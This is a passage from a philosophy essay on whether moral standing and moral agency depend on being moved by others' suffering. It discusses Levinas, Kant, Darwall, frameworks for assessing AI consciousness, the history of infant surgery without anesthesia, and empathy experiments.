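### Levinas and the face

For Levinas, ethics begins with authority. He was born in Lithuania, became a French citizen, and spent most of the Second World War in a German prisoner-of-war camp while the Nazis and their collaborators murdered most of his family. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), he argued that meeting another person is unlike meeting anything else, because the other makes a demand on me before I have decided what to think of him.

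Levinas calls what I meet in this way the face. The face is the other's presence as someone who is exposed to me, who can die, and whom my ideas about him never fully capture. It is not his features, and Levinas once said that the best way to encounter someone is not even to notice the color of his eyes. The other's exposure makes murder possible and also forbids it. Levinas expresses this demand in the words of the biblical commandment against killing. He knows that people disobey it every day, but the murderer still wrongs someone who already had a claim on him. In later writings, Levinas adds that the face also commands me not to let the other die alone, as Deckard managed to do by staying with Roy on the roof.

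For Levinas, responsibility comes before knowledge and choice. Suppose a stranger knocks on a woman's door at night and calls for help. She may open the door, ask who is there, or pretend to be out, but all of these are answers, and she never chose to be the one who had to give one. If she first tries to establish what kind of person he is and whether he deserves her help, she treats him as a case to classify. She must still hear the knock before she can respond, so Levinas's view is more plausible if it concerns the authority of the stranger's claim on her rather than the order of events. That claim doesn't depend on what she can prove about him or on whether she accepts it.

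Levinas differs from Mencius, Hume and Schopenhauer, who describe the psychology of the person who is moved. If hardly anyone felt alarm at the sight of a child about to fall into a well, Mencius would be wrong about human nature, and Hume would have to explain morality in some other way. Levinas would not have to change his view, because he holds that the child's claim on the onlooker does not depend on what onlookers feel. In his view, a man who walks past someone drowning in a river is under the same command as a woman who jumps in to help, even if he has never felt anything for anyone.

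For Levinas, the other's claim does not weaken with distance or dislike, so he avoids the usual problem of bias. He faces a different problem, because unlimited responsibility gives no guidance when two people need help at once. Levinas answers that there is always a third person, who is also my neighbor. I then have to compare people who are each incomparable, which requires knowledge, laws and institutions. This brings back something like Smith's impartial judge, although Levinas thinks the judge serves a responsibility that was there first.

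A skeptic will ask why another's vulnerability should oblige anyone, since a thief may see it as an opportunity. Levinas doesn't offer an argument that would convince the thief, and he would say that demanding one already treats the other's life as something to be weighed. This is a powerful description of conscience, because anyone who asks for a reason not to push the child into the well does seem to have gone wrong already. But the same reply would protect any alleged command from criticism, including commands that most people now think nobody should obey, so it cannot be the whole defense.

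The drowning man commanded nothing of the lifebuoy beside the path, though it was closer to him than anyone was. Levinas must therefore explain who can be commanded as well as who commands. In *Otherwise than Being* (1974), he says that only a subject that eats can be for another. Giving someone bread means something because the giver could have enjoyed it and can go hungry without it. On this view, responsibility depends on having a body that can enjoy things and suffer. Levinas does not say that the responsible person must also feel compassion, and it would be hard for him to require this without exempting callous people from the command.

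He is least clear about who or what has a face. In an essay from the 1970s, he remembered Bobby, a stray dog that barked happily to greet the prisoners in his camp, while the guards and the local people saw them as less than human. He called Bobby the last Kantian in Nazi Germany, but added that the dog lacked the brain to turn its drives into universal maxims. In a 1986 interview, he said that one cannot entirely refuse a dog a face, but that the human face comes first and we understand the animal's in light of it. He also said he didn't know whether a snake has a face.

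This was an honest answer, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his view. If the face commands before any knowledge, a person facing a snake should not have to wonder whether it has one. To settle the doubt, the person would probably ask whether snakes feel pain or fear death, and would then be seeking knowledge to find out whether he was responsible.

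## The view that knowledge of minds comes first

Many philosophers and scientists would ask whether any being, including Levinas's snake, can suffer. They think we should be moved by a being because it can suffer, and that our reactions do not settle whether it can. Even if every passer-by had wept for the lifebuoy, only the drowning man could have suffered. If this view is right, a man who was never moved would lack kindness but could still know everything there is to know about who is suffering.

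### From behavior to minds

In 1865, Mill argued by analogy from a regular sequence he found in his own case, in which something happens to his body, he has a feeling, and then he behaves in a certain way. When another man burns his hand and cries out, Mill infers that a feeling came between the burn and the cry. Wittgenstein mocked the step from one case to all the others as irresponsible, in a remark that Torrance (2013) quotes in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*. Mill could observe the sequence in himself thousands of times and still know little about other people, just as a man who opened one locker a thousand times, and always found a coat in it, would still know little about the other lockers.

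Inference to the best explanation avoids this problem. Suppose a woman limps, keeps her weight off one foot, takes a painkiller and walks normally an hour later. The hypothesis that her foot hurt explains all of this, and it predicts that she will limp again when the drug wears off. People believe in germs for the same kind of reason. But a philosophical zombie would limp too. If the information processing in the woman's brain explains her behavior by itself, the feeling of pain seems to add nothing to the explanation.

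Torrance replies by imagining two people whose bodies and behavior are alike in every relevant respect, although only one feels anything. Nothing in nature could explain the difference. So unless consciousness is a complete mystery, it must depend on features that investigators could in principle find. This is a good reason to believe that other people have feelings, since they share our biology. It is a weaker reason to believe the same of a being that behaves as we do but has a very different physical makeup, because nobody knows which of our features matter.

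The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made prediction the test of having a mind. In what he called the intentional stance, we treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. The practical way to play against a chess computer, for example, is to assume that it wants to save its queen. Dennett held that anything whose behavior this method reliably predicts really has beliefs.

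Cerbone (2019), in *All Souls*, argues that the intentional stance is quite different from Wittgenstein's attitude towards a soul, though the two can sound alike. One difference is that a chess player can take up the stance towards a computer because it works and drop it when the game ends, and she owes the computer nothing in either case. The stance also suits beliefs better than pain. A player can correctly predict that the computer will protect its queen without learning whether losing the queen would hurt the computer.

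### Consciousness indicators

Researchers who want evidence about feeling itself have turned to theories of consciousness. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, proposed assessing AI systems in detail against what these theories say consciousness requires. For example, global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a limited-capacity "workspace" broadcasts it to many specialized parts of the mind, so an assessor would look for such a workspace. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) counts fourteen such indicators in the 2023 report and notes that the report assumes computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) presents the results as a guide to how confident we should be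 that a particular system is conscious, so a system does not pass or fail the assessment.

Since many theorists reject computational functionalism, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, try to include their theories as well. They distinguish five levels on which consciousness might depend: a system's behavior, its computations, the physical causal structure that carries them out, the self-maintenance typical of a living organism, and the organism's dealings with its environment. They propose indicators for every level, 37 in all, and combine the results in a formula:

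P(C | E) = Σ P(L* = i) × P(Cᵢ | E)

The left side is the probability that the system is conscious, given the evidence. On the right, P(L* = i) is the assessor's confidence that level i is the one that matters, and P(Cᵢ | E) is the probability, given the evidence, that the system has what consciousness would require at that level. The assessor multiplies the two for each level and adds the results. Suppose she divides her confidence equally between computation and self-maintenance, and judges from the evidence that a chatbot has a 0.6 chance of meeting the first requirement and no chance of meeting the second. Her probability that the chatbot is conscious is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3.

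Using their own illustrative settings, Chandaria and colleagues get scores of 1.000 for a healthy adult, 0.913 for a fly and 0.000 for a thermostat. Current large language models score 0.397 if the assessor reads the evidence generously and weights all five levels equally. Other readings and weightings give scores from below 0.01 to about 0.8, which Chandaria and colleagues present as a sign of how much depends on the assumptions, not as a measured range. Assessors disagree partly about the systems themselves. Interpretability researchers have found a small set of internal representations in current models that works somewhat like a global workspace, though others dispute the label. But two assessors could agree about the workspace and still disagree about consciousness, because one of them thinks that only a living thing with something at stake can feel.

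All this makes the view that knowledge comes first hard to apply, because people who waited for agreement among theories before letting a doubtful case move them could wait a very long time. It doesn't refute the view, since a question can have an answer that nobody has found.

### Reactions that go wrong

The case for waiting is that reactions are easy to trigger. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that could imitate a psychotherapist, largely by turning a user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Film audiences cry when Bambi's mother dies. Neither the secretary nor the audiences need have been mistaken about minds, since she knew she was typing to a program and they don't believe that a drawing can suffer. But if people can be moved when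 they know that nobody is suffering, their reactions are weak evidence of suffering.

Over-attribution means crediting something with consciousness it lacks, and under-attribution means denying consciousness to something that has it. Chandaria and colleagues suggest that people evolved to over-attribute because, for our ancestors, failing to notice another agent could do more harm than imagining one. They worry that people who believed unconscious machines were suffering might divert resources from humans and animals that do suffer. Torrance gives the same warning, and adds that oppressors have often denied other people's capacity for suffering to excuse their brutality. People's reactions also seem to depend more on appearance than on biology. Few people feel much for a fly, though it has a body to keep alive and scores far higher than a chatbot on the illustrative figures above.

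### Surgery on newborns

Well into the 1980s, surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anesthesia, even though newborns look human, cry loudly and usually have adults nearby who love them. *What is Pain?*, a lecture on the history of pain, quotes a 1938 surgical manual whose author claimed that "no anesthetic is required" even for major operations on young infants, and that a sponge dipped in sugar water would often keep the baby calm.

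*Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (Anand and Hickey, 1988), a review first published in 1987, describes the reasons doctors gave. Early researchers had pricked newborns with pins and seen the whole body move, where an older child would pull the limb away. They concluded that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, took no part in the reaction and that the baby did not perceive pain. Others pointed out that many of a newborn's nerves lack a full coating of myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up signals. Some argued that babies would not remember the pain, or that it was naturally dulled to protect them during birth. *Infant Pain Denial* (Fernández-Fontecha, 2025) traces such skepticism from 1890 to 1950 and connects it with rivalry among specialists in child study, behavioral psychology and pediatrics over who would be recognized as the authority on children.

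Disbelief was only part of the explanation, however. The Conversation's *The mystery of how babies experience pain* says clinicians did not think babies were completely incapable of pain, but were unsure how much they felt and feared the drugs might be too dangerous. *Fetal Pain*, a medical review, says many clinicians cited the risks of opiates rather than evidence that babies were insensitive to pain. *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers* reports a late-1980s survey of pediatric anesthetists in Britain and Ireland, in which only about 13 percent thought newborns felt no pain. An anesthetist who withheld fentanyl, a strong opioid, for fear of stopping a premature baby's breathing may have cared a great deal about the baby.

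Babies in the operating room often received a drug that paralyzed their muscles, which kept them from moving or grimacing but did not make an incision hurt any less. Fiona Moultrie, a pediatrician at the University of Oxford, says that doctors at the time took most of what infants did to be reflexes. During painful bedside procedures, babies showed visible signs of pain, but *The fetal pain paradox* says that clinicians disregarded them because neurological studies had concluded that newborns could not feel pain.

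*Discovering Pain in Newborn Infants* (Anand, 2019) revisits Anand's best-known trial, which appeared in *The Lancet* in 1987. The trial involved sixteen premature babies who needed surgery to close a blood vessel near the heart. All received a paralyzing drug and nitrous oxide, a weak anesthetic, and eight also received fentanyl. The researchers compared the two groups' hormonal responses to the operation, which they could measure even though the babies could not move.

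Anand and Hickey report that fentanyl abolished the hormonal and metabolic stress response. Halothane, an anesthetic gas, reduced it in a separate trial with full-term babies. Newborns operated on under minimal anesthesia had shown stress responses three to five times as large as those of adults, though shorter. In the trials, babies who received strong anesthetics were also more stable during surgery and had fewer complications afterwards. Sixteen babies are too few to establish much about complications, but the hormonal results were hard to reconcile with the idea that surgery barely affected a newborn.

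Anand and Hickey also answered the older arguments. Adults also feel pain through nerves with little or no myelin, and although a newborn's signals travel more slowly, they have a shorter distance to travel. Pain-sensitive nerve endings are at least as dense in a newborn's skin as in an adult's. In one controlled study, the waking or sleeping behavior of 90 percent of newborns changed for more than 22 hours after circumcision, compared with 16 percent of uncircumcised babies. In a similar study, babies given a local anesthetic for the operation did not show these changes.

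According to the summary of Washington University School of Medicine's *Kanwaljeet S. Anand Oral History* (2019), Anand's colleagues were lukewarm about his work at first. Newspapers then sensationalized it as a story of disgraceful doctors, and later printed apologies. Parents also applied pressure. Jill Lawson publicized the death of her premature son, Jeffrey, after open-heart surgery without anesthesia. Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, thinks personal stories like hers changed practice as much as research did.

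### The reply from those who put response first

Philosophers such as Winch and Gaita can accept all these findings. They would ask why a baby's hormone levels should trouble anyone. One answer is that the levels suggest pain, but another blood test would not show someone why a baby's pain should trouble her. Evidence of pain counts as a reason to help only for someone who is already moved by other people's pain, and a torturer could use the same test to confirm that he was causing pain.

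A defender of the knowledge-first view can accept all this, which shows that knowledge alone does not make people care. But the surgeons' first question was whether the babies were in pain, and evidence can bear on that even if no one cares about the answer. *When Should We Protect AI?* similarly separates the question of how we might know that a system is conscious, which Butlin and colleagues' indicators address, from the question of what we should then do.

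The reply is more persuasive about where the evidence comes from. Anyone who treats a hormone as a sign of pain must first have connected it with beings who were in pain, and people knew that their friends could suffer without needing a blood test. Measures of infant pain also started from ordinary signs. *Personal perspectives*, a memoir of the research, describes how psychologists developed a scale for newborns by coding their facial movements. *How Could We Know When a Robot was a Moral Patient?* (2021) recommends counting an artificial system as a moral patient to the extent that it shares cognitive mechanisms with animals and other beings we already count. Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge that behavioral tests for AI are hard to calibrate because no machine is a confirmed case of consciousness. In each case, the test relies on beings whose minds its designers already accept.

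Tests can still sometimes overrule reactions. People checked the first thermometers against their own sense of hot and cold, and thermometers now correct that sense. Those who put response first can accept this, because they think people learn to correct their responses by living with others. A new father may hear every cry as pain until a nurse teaches him to recognize hunger. Anand and Hickey cite studies in which trained observers reliably told cries of pain from cries of hunger or fear, and sound analysis confirmed the differences. The father learns by listening again with someone who is better at telling the cries apart. Still, the nurse is giving him evidence, so this correction is closer to the knowledge-first view than it may seem.

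Asking for more evidence can also wrong someone. Cerbone imagines the masters in Wittgenstein's story accepting that their slaves feel pain after studying the slaves' brains. The slaves would be better off, but Cerbone thinks they would probably resent that the masters needed such tests before acknowledging them. A woman who had surgery without anesthesia as a baby might feel the same about the trials of the 1980s.

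The infant case supports each side on a different point. The knowledge-first view is right that reactions alone can't be trusted, since doctors and nurses who were capable of pity took part in these operations. Nobody could have seen distress in the face of a paralyzed baby, and researchers learned the size of the stress response only by measuring it. An anxious anesthetist also could not learn from pity whether fentanyl would do more good than harm.

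But the case counts against the idea that people should hold back their responses until they have established that a being can feel. Clinicians did hold back. They saw the babies crying and grimacing but set this aside in favor of a theory that turned out to be wrong. Anand and Hickey say that none of their data show whether newborns experience pain subjectively as older children and adults do, but they still concluded that "humane considerations should apply as forcefully" to newborns as to older patients. Practice therefore changed before anyone had established whether newborns have that subjective experience.

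The case does not show that being moved is necessary for knowing about pain. A researcher who felt nothing for babies could have run the same trial and read the same hormone levels. But he would have relied on other people for the idea that these levels were worth measuring, much as the man with no sense of humor relies on other people's laughter.

### Is moral status found or conferred?

Whether babies in 1938 could suffer did not depend on what surgeons believed. Torrance defends this kind of realism about both consciousness and moral status. He imagines a robot gardener that gives convincing signs of distress when its owner mistreats it for not keeping the lawn up to standard. For a realist, whether the robot is really distressed is a matter of fact, and whether the owner wrongs it depends largely on that fact. Torrance compares this with the search for life on other planets. Astronomers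 may disagree about how to detect life, but agreeing that a planet has life would not make it true.

The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel defend different versions of a relational view. Torrance describes this as the view that questions about a robot's feelings and moral status have no correct answers beyond those that emerge from the way a society comes to live with robots. Gunkel emphasizes the problem of other minds. If nobody can verify that another being is conscious, consciousness is an awkward condition for moral concern, and those who set the condition usually decide who meets it. The history of infant surgery lends this worry some support, because the experts who demanded proof of pain also judged the evidence.

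Torrance imagines a convention of future robots debating whether human beings are conscious. Some argue that there is no fact of the matter and that the answer depends on robot society. Hardly any human listening would accept this, because each of us knows that there is a fact in our own case. The example is effective against a relational view of consciousness, but it is less decisive about moral status, since someone could hold that pain is real and that communities decide whose pain counts.

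That position has the same problem with newborns that Mulhall had with Bryant. It implies that if surgeons, parents and lawmakers in 1938 had all agreed that infants' pain did not count, operating on a baby without anesthesia would not have wronged it. A relationist could reply that the agreement was never complete, because mothers took their babies' cries seriously. But then the wrong depends on whether somebody objected, and there was as much reason to spare an abandoned baby who had nobody to object for it. Realism better explains why the surgeons' mistake mattered. It is also compatible with much of what Winch, Gaita and Cavell say, because people may first recognize another's suffering by responding to it without their response making the suffering real or important.

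Realism is less helpful to someone who has to act before the facts are known. Torrance lists eleven conditions for judging artificial agents, from brain-like structure and metabolism to social fluency and reports of inner experience, and he expects people to disagree about their relative importance. The owner of the robot gardener cannot wait for them to agree, because the lawn needs mowing every week. Anand and Hickey faced the same difficulty with newborns, and advised doctors to weigh the risks and benefits of anesthesia for each baby, as they would for any other patient.

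## The view that reason makes a moral agent

A doctor who weighs the risks of anesthesia for a newborn needs good judgment more than tender feeling, and some philosophers think the same is true of moral agents in general. On their view, the second passer-by at the river, who helps on principle without feeling anything, lacks nothing that a moral agent needs. She understands her reason to help and acts on it, and if she had stayed on the path, people could have asked her to justify herself. She can therefore act for moral reasons and answer for what she does.

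Kant gave the classic statement of this view in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He argues that a moral law such as "You ought not to lie" applies to every being with reason, not only to humans. An intelligent species without pity would still have to obey it, so the law's authority can't come from feelings that humans happen to have.

### Kant's two benefactors

Kant begins with a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even children, because a good reputation is profitable. His motive is selfish. The motive is harder to identify when someone enjoys doing the right thing. Some people are so sympathetic that they take pleasure in spreading happiness, with no thought of gain. Kant says their conduct deserves praise and encouragement but has no true moral worth.

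Kant then supposes that one of these people is so full of grief that other people's troubles no longer touch him. The man can still help, and he "tears himself out of this deadly insensibility" to do so purely from duty. According to Kant, his help has genuine moral worth only now. A second man is cold by temperament, perhaps because he bears his own sufferings patiently and expects others to do the same. If he helps from duty, he gives himself a higher worth than a good-natured temperament could.

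Kant takes sympathy away from his example so that readers can see the motive of duty at work, not because he thinks kindness spoils a good deed. He prefers duty because sympathy leads people to do right only by luck. The American philosopher Barbara Herman gives the example of a man struggling with a heavy package late at night at the back door of an art museum. A sympathetic passer-by might help him load a stolen painting into his van. Someone acting from duty would also want to know whether it was right to help.

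Kant works out what duty requires by asking whether a person could will that everyone act on his principle. Suppose the man who walked past the river thinks that other people's troubles are none of his business. Kant admits that a world where nobody helped anybody could exist, but he argues that the man could not will it, because he will sometimes need help himself. Schopenhauer objected that this appeals to self-interest. Kantians usually reply that the man is making an exception of himself, since he relies on others' help but won't give any. This is a better argument, but it doesn't clearly apply to someone who would rather drown than ask for help. Kant's cold man, who expects others to be as tough as he is, could easily be such a person.

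Kant also makes sympathy look more self-regarding than it has to be. His sympathetic people delight in others' contentment "insofar as it is their own work", so they may be partly pleased with themselves. The first passer-by at the river was horrified by what was happening to a stranger. His horror could still have misled him, as sympathy does at the museum, but it was about the stranger, so Kant's comparison of sympathy with the desire for honor is hard to accept.

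The first of Kant's benefactors was sympathetic until his grief, and the second has some sympathy, though little. So, like the worn-out lifeguard, they don't show that someone who had never felt anything for anyone could act well.

### Respect and moral feeling

Hume thought that reason alone could never move anyone to act. Kant thought it could, through what he called respect for the moral law. He expected critics to accuse him of taking refuge in an obscure feeling, and replied that respect is a feeling, but one that reason produces through one of its own concepts, while other feelings come from outside influences. When I recognize that a law applies to me regardless of what I want, the thought checks my self-love, and my awareness of this is respect. Because the feeling is an effect of the law on me, it can't be what gives the law its authority.

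If the second passer-by acts from respect, something does move her, but it seems to be the law rather than the drowning man. Kant says that respect for a person is really respect for the law of which the person gives an example. The drowning man isn't setting an example of anything, and Gaita would say that Kant has overlooked him.

Kant gives a better answer later in the *Groundwork*, where he restates the moral law as a requirement to treat humanity in every person as an end and never merely as a means. Respecting this law means treating the man's life as mattering for its own sake. Her principle therefore leads her to attend to him, and the respect she feels is a response to his claim on her. She is moved to pay attention and be ready to act, and her feelings are partly moved too, although she feels no sympathy.

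In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant describes moral feeling as the capacity to feel pleasure or displeasure simply from being aware that an action agrees or conflicts with duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality* notes that he draws heavily on observation in this book, although he wanted to keep the foundations of morality free of it. Nobody can have a duty to acquire moral feeling, because a person must already have it to be bound by any duty. Kant adds that no human being lacks it entirely, and that anyone who did would be "morally dead".

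This resembles Mencius's claim that whoever lacks compassion is not human, but Kant means a different feeling. Mencius's onlooker feels alarm for the child at the well. Kant's moral feeling is about one's own conduct, such as the discomfort the second passer-by would feel if she caught herself walking on. She could have strong moral feeling and no compassion. Kant therefore agrees that a human agent must be able to feel something, but he doesn't require a feeling for the person who suffers. Someone who felt nothing at another's pain and nothing at having caused it would fail Kant's condition too.

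### The duty to cultivate sympathy

In the same book, Kant distinguishes two kinds of sympathy. One spreads between people like warmth or a contagious disease. The other is a willingness to share in others' feelings, which he calls free because it depends on reason. He is wary of the first kind because if I let a friend's pain infect me when I can't relieve it, two people suffer instead of one, and nobody can have a duty to increase the suffering in the world. Kant praises a Stoic sage who wants a friend so that he can stand by him and rescue him. When he cannot rescue him, the sage says to himself, "What is it to me?" Gaita uses the same words as an example of callousness. Deckard could do nothing for Roy on the roof either, but it seems better that he stayed and watched than if he had shrugged.

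But Kant adds that people have an indirect duty to cultivate their natural compassion. They should not try to spare themselves painful feelings by avoiding sickrooms, debtors' prisons or places where poor people live. Nature gave us these feelings, he says, to do what the thought of duty alone might not accomplish.

Read literally, this makes sympathy a reserve motive for when duty is too weak. It could also mean that sympathy helps people see what duty requires. Someone who never visits a debtors' prison won't learn what the prisoners need, and a visitor who remains unmoved may not notice. The second reading better explains the advice to go to such places, and it fits better with the cold man, whose sense of duty was strong enough to make him help. If it is right, Kant accepts a modest version of the epistemic claim that being moved shows people what matters.

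Several recent scholars conclude that, for Kant, people need sympathetic feeling to fulfill their duties. Hildebrand rejects this reading in *Feeling, cognition, and the eighteenth-century context of Kantian sympathy*. He argues that Kant adapted much of his account of sympathy from Smith, and that Kant considers only reflective rather than instinctive sympathy properly moral. Whichever reading is right, only a moral agent can have a duty to cultivate a feeling, so if the second passer-by is at fault for neglecting this duty, she must be a moral agent.

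### Standing as the authority to make demands

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall developed a modern Kantian account of moral standing in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Suppose a man is standing on a woman's foot. One reason for him to move is that she is in pain and pain is bad. Anyone who could get him off her foot has this reason too, and a sympathetic person would respond to it. The other reason is that she can demand that he move, because he has no right to stand there. This reason depends on her authority to make the demand, and it applies to him in particular. Darwall calls it a second-personal reason.

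Darwall holds that to blame someone is to make a demand of him, which makes sense only if he can recognize the demand as justified and hold himself to it. People may shout at a dog to get it off the sofa, but they don't expect it to accept that it had no right to be there. The man who walked past the river could understand why others condemn him, so on this view he is a moral agent whether or not he feels anything for the victim. Darwall also thinks that people who can hold themselves to such demands have equal authority to make them.

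Accounts based on compassion can miss Darwall's distinction between care and respect. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against her will may care deeply about her welfare, but he fails to respect her authority to refuse. Feeling more compassion for her might only make him more determined to operate.

The account works less well for a baby in the river, who cannot demand anything. Darwall suggests that others can act as trustees and make demands on the baby's behalf. But a passer-by who leaves the baby to drown wrongs the baby, not just its trustees, and the most obvious reason to save it is that it will otherwise die. Darwall explains what agents owe to one another better than he explains why they should help a being that can suffer but cannot make demands. His moral agents have feelings, including guilt and resentment, and must be able to see things from one another's point of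 view, but they don't need to feel pity.

### The case against empathy

Prinz and the psychologist Paul Bloom argue that morality would be better off without empathy, in the sense of sharing another's feelings. In the extracts collected in *Not By Empathy Alone*, Prinz still gives other emotions a central role, so he is not a Kantian. If he is right, he has ruled out empathy as a rival to reason but has not shown that reason alone is enough to make a moral agent.

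In *Against Empathy* (2016), Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight that picks out certain people here and now and leaves others in the dark (quoted at length in Persson and Savulescu, *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, 2017). People can empathize with only one or two others at a time, so empathy gives them little sense of how much worse a thousand deaths are than one. It can also contribute to violence when feeling for the victims of an attack makes people want revenge. Bloom prefers compassion and concern, which he thinks people can have without empathy. He says it would be odd to claim empathy for millions of malaria victims, but perfectly normal to be concerned about them.

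Prinz adds that empathy is a weak motive. He cites a study in which people who had just found a dime in a phone booth were much more likely to help a stranger who had dropped some papers. In another, participants who had given electric shocks to an innocent person were more willing to make fundraising calls for charity. Happiness and guilt therefore seem able to make people help without sharing the other person's feelings. In *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity*, researchers asked participants to take another person's perspective before deciding how much money to give that person. They expected this to increase giving, but it made no difference.

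Persson and Savulescu reply that Prinz can't easily claim both that empathy barely motivates people and that it makes them favor the wrong people. Prinz's strongest evidence of favoritism comes from *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995), which reports two experiments. In one, participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a terminally ill ten-year-old on a charity's waiting list for a drug that would make her remaining years more comfortable. The researchers asked some participants to listen objectively and others to imagine how Sheri felt. All could then move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children who had waited longer or needed it more. About a third of the objective listeners moved her up, compared with 73 percent of those who had imagined her feelings.

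In the other experiment, participants assigned a more pleasant task to one worker and a less pleasant task to another. Those who felt for one of the workers were more likely to favor that worker. The participants who showed favoritism agreed with the rest that it was less fair and less moral. They still knew the principle, but their feeling for one person outweighed it. Batson concludes that compassion and the desire to be just are separate motives that can work together or conflict.

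Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested whether people would give more consistently if they knew about such biases. The researchers paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania five dollars each for an unrelated survey, then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some participants saw a picture and a short description of a hungry girl, and others read statistics about starvation in Africa. Half first read a short lesson explaining that people usually react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. Average donations were as follows:

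| | One identified girl | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| After the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made donors more consistent, but only because they gave the girl about half as much. They gave hardly any more in response to the statistics. The researchers, quoted by the British Psychological Society, said that "Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness".

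The role of sympathy in these results is uncertain. Participants' reported feelings did not differ significantly between the groups, although feelings and donations were most closely correlated among people who saw the girl without the lesson. Small and colleagues also worried that participants might have taken the lesson as a hint to give less, so they ran a second study to check. Each group had only about thirty people. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the first study with about a thousand people in 2023 and did not find that people gave more to an identified victim.

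Even if the original results are right, they only partly help Bloom. They support his claim that people neglect large numbers, but they also suggest that thinking about a bias can make people less generous. A Kantian could point out that the lesson covered how donors behave but not what they owe to hungry people. The study therefore didn't test whether a moral argument could have raised donations.

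### Correcting concern

Persson and Savulescu accept that empathy is biased but think people should reform it rather than do without it. They take empathizing to be imagining what another feels, which people can do deliberately. A smoker may hardly think about the pain of lung cancer twenty years from now, but she can remind herself that it will be just as real as pain today and make an effort to imagine it. People can do the same for strangers. They can also imagine the suffering of one person chosen at random from a large group, then remind themselves that each of the others suffers as much. Persson and Savulescu don't expect this to remove every bias.

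The experiments count against concern for others as well as unreflective affective empathy. Persson and Savulescu themselves say that compassion and concern are biased too, since people feel more of both for friends and for single, identifiable victims. Batson's experiment supports this, because what he called "empathy" was closer to compassion. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) sets out his view that such concern probably evolved from parental care. If so, even concern for strangers should be strongest when they remind us of our children, as a sick ten-year-old might.

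The experiments therefore count against unexamined concern, and the reply works only for concern that reflection has corrected. But to treat Sheri fairly, a participant needs to know how long the other children have waited and how badly they need the drug, and he needs a principle for comparing the children's claims. Imagining each child's suffering more vividly may make him care about all of them, but it won't settle who should come first. So reason both widens compassion and supplies the standard for correcting it.

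Prinz wants people to condemn types of action, such as stealing or torture, and to avoid thinking about particular victims, since that might bias them. Persson and Savulescu object that parents can teach children to feel outrage at almost anything, including working on Sundays. Torture is different because it hurts someone, so we have to think about victims to explain why the outrage is justified. Outrage also gives people little reason to help after an earthquake, when nobody has done wrong.

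Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, studied people who make large sacrifices to help strangers. They compared 119 effective altruists, who use evidence to decide where their donations will do the most good, with 65 people who had donated organs to strangers and 176 members of the general population. The effective altruists generally did better on tests of reasoning, and the organ donors scored higher on measures of empathy. Both groups chose effective charities over ineffective ones more often than the general population did. The effective altruists reported giving away an average of 15.5 percent of their income, and the organ donors 10.5 percent.

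Within the groups, people with higher empathy scores tended to be more impartial or to choose more effective charities on several measures, and higher scores didn't go with significantly less altruism in any group. Better reasoning also predicted support for effective charities among the effective altruists and organ donors, but effective altruists with higher reasoning scores gave away less of their income. These are correlations, so they don't show that empathy or reasoning caused anyone to give. The main empathy score combined concern for others, awareness of one's own feelings and a lack of psychopathic traits, and didn't directly measure whether people share others' pain. The results are evidence against the idea that concern generally makes people less impartial, but Bloom can accept them, since he wants people to keep their concern.

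Persson and Savulescu doubt that someone could act morally without ever having felt for anyone. A woman who grabs a pedestrian to keep him from stepping in front of a bus has no time to imagine his feelings, but they suggest that she may have formed the habit by empathizing with people in the past. The second passer-by could have arrived at her principle in a similar way, though Kant would say that she could also have reached it by asking what she could will for everyone. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett defends a broadly Kantian view by appealing to autistic people who have difficulty with empathy but care a great deal about doing what is right.

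## What a failure to respond reveals

The third passer-by at the river left the drowning man to die. He may have known the facts without grasping that they gave him a reason to act, or he may have been incapable of being moved. He may also have thought that something else mattered more, or begun to feel pity and suppressed it. We can't tell which is true from his behavior alone, and these possibilities have different consequences for the claim that a moral agent must be able to be moved.

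### Seminarians in a hurry

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, based an experiment on the parable of the Good Samaritan. They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk, either on the parable or on the jobs that suit seminary graduates, and sent them one at a time to another building to record it. An assistant told some students they were late, some that they should go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. In an alley on the way, each student passed an accomplice of the researchers slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed. The man coughed twice and groaned as the student went by.

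Of the 40 students, 16 offered some kind of help. The rate was 63 percent among those with time to spare, 45 percent among those told to go straight over, and 10 percent among those who thought they were late. Of the students preparing to discuss the Good Samaritan, 53 percent helped, compared with 29 percent of the others. This difference was not statistically significant, but a study of 40 people could easily fail to confirm a real difference of that size. On several occasions a student on his way to discuss the parable stepped right over the victim, but this famous detail doesn't show that the topic had no effect.

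Almost all the hurried students said afterwards that the man might have needed help. But some hadn't realized this as they passed him, and Darley and Batson conclude that they did not see the scene in the alley as calling for an ethical decision. Others arrived looking anxious and seemed to have decided not to stop. They had some excuse, because the experimenter was depending on them to be on time, and Darley and Batson attribute their behavior to conflict rather than callousness.

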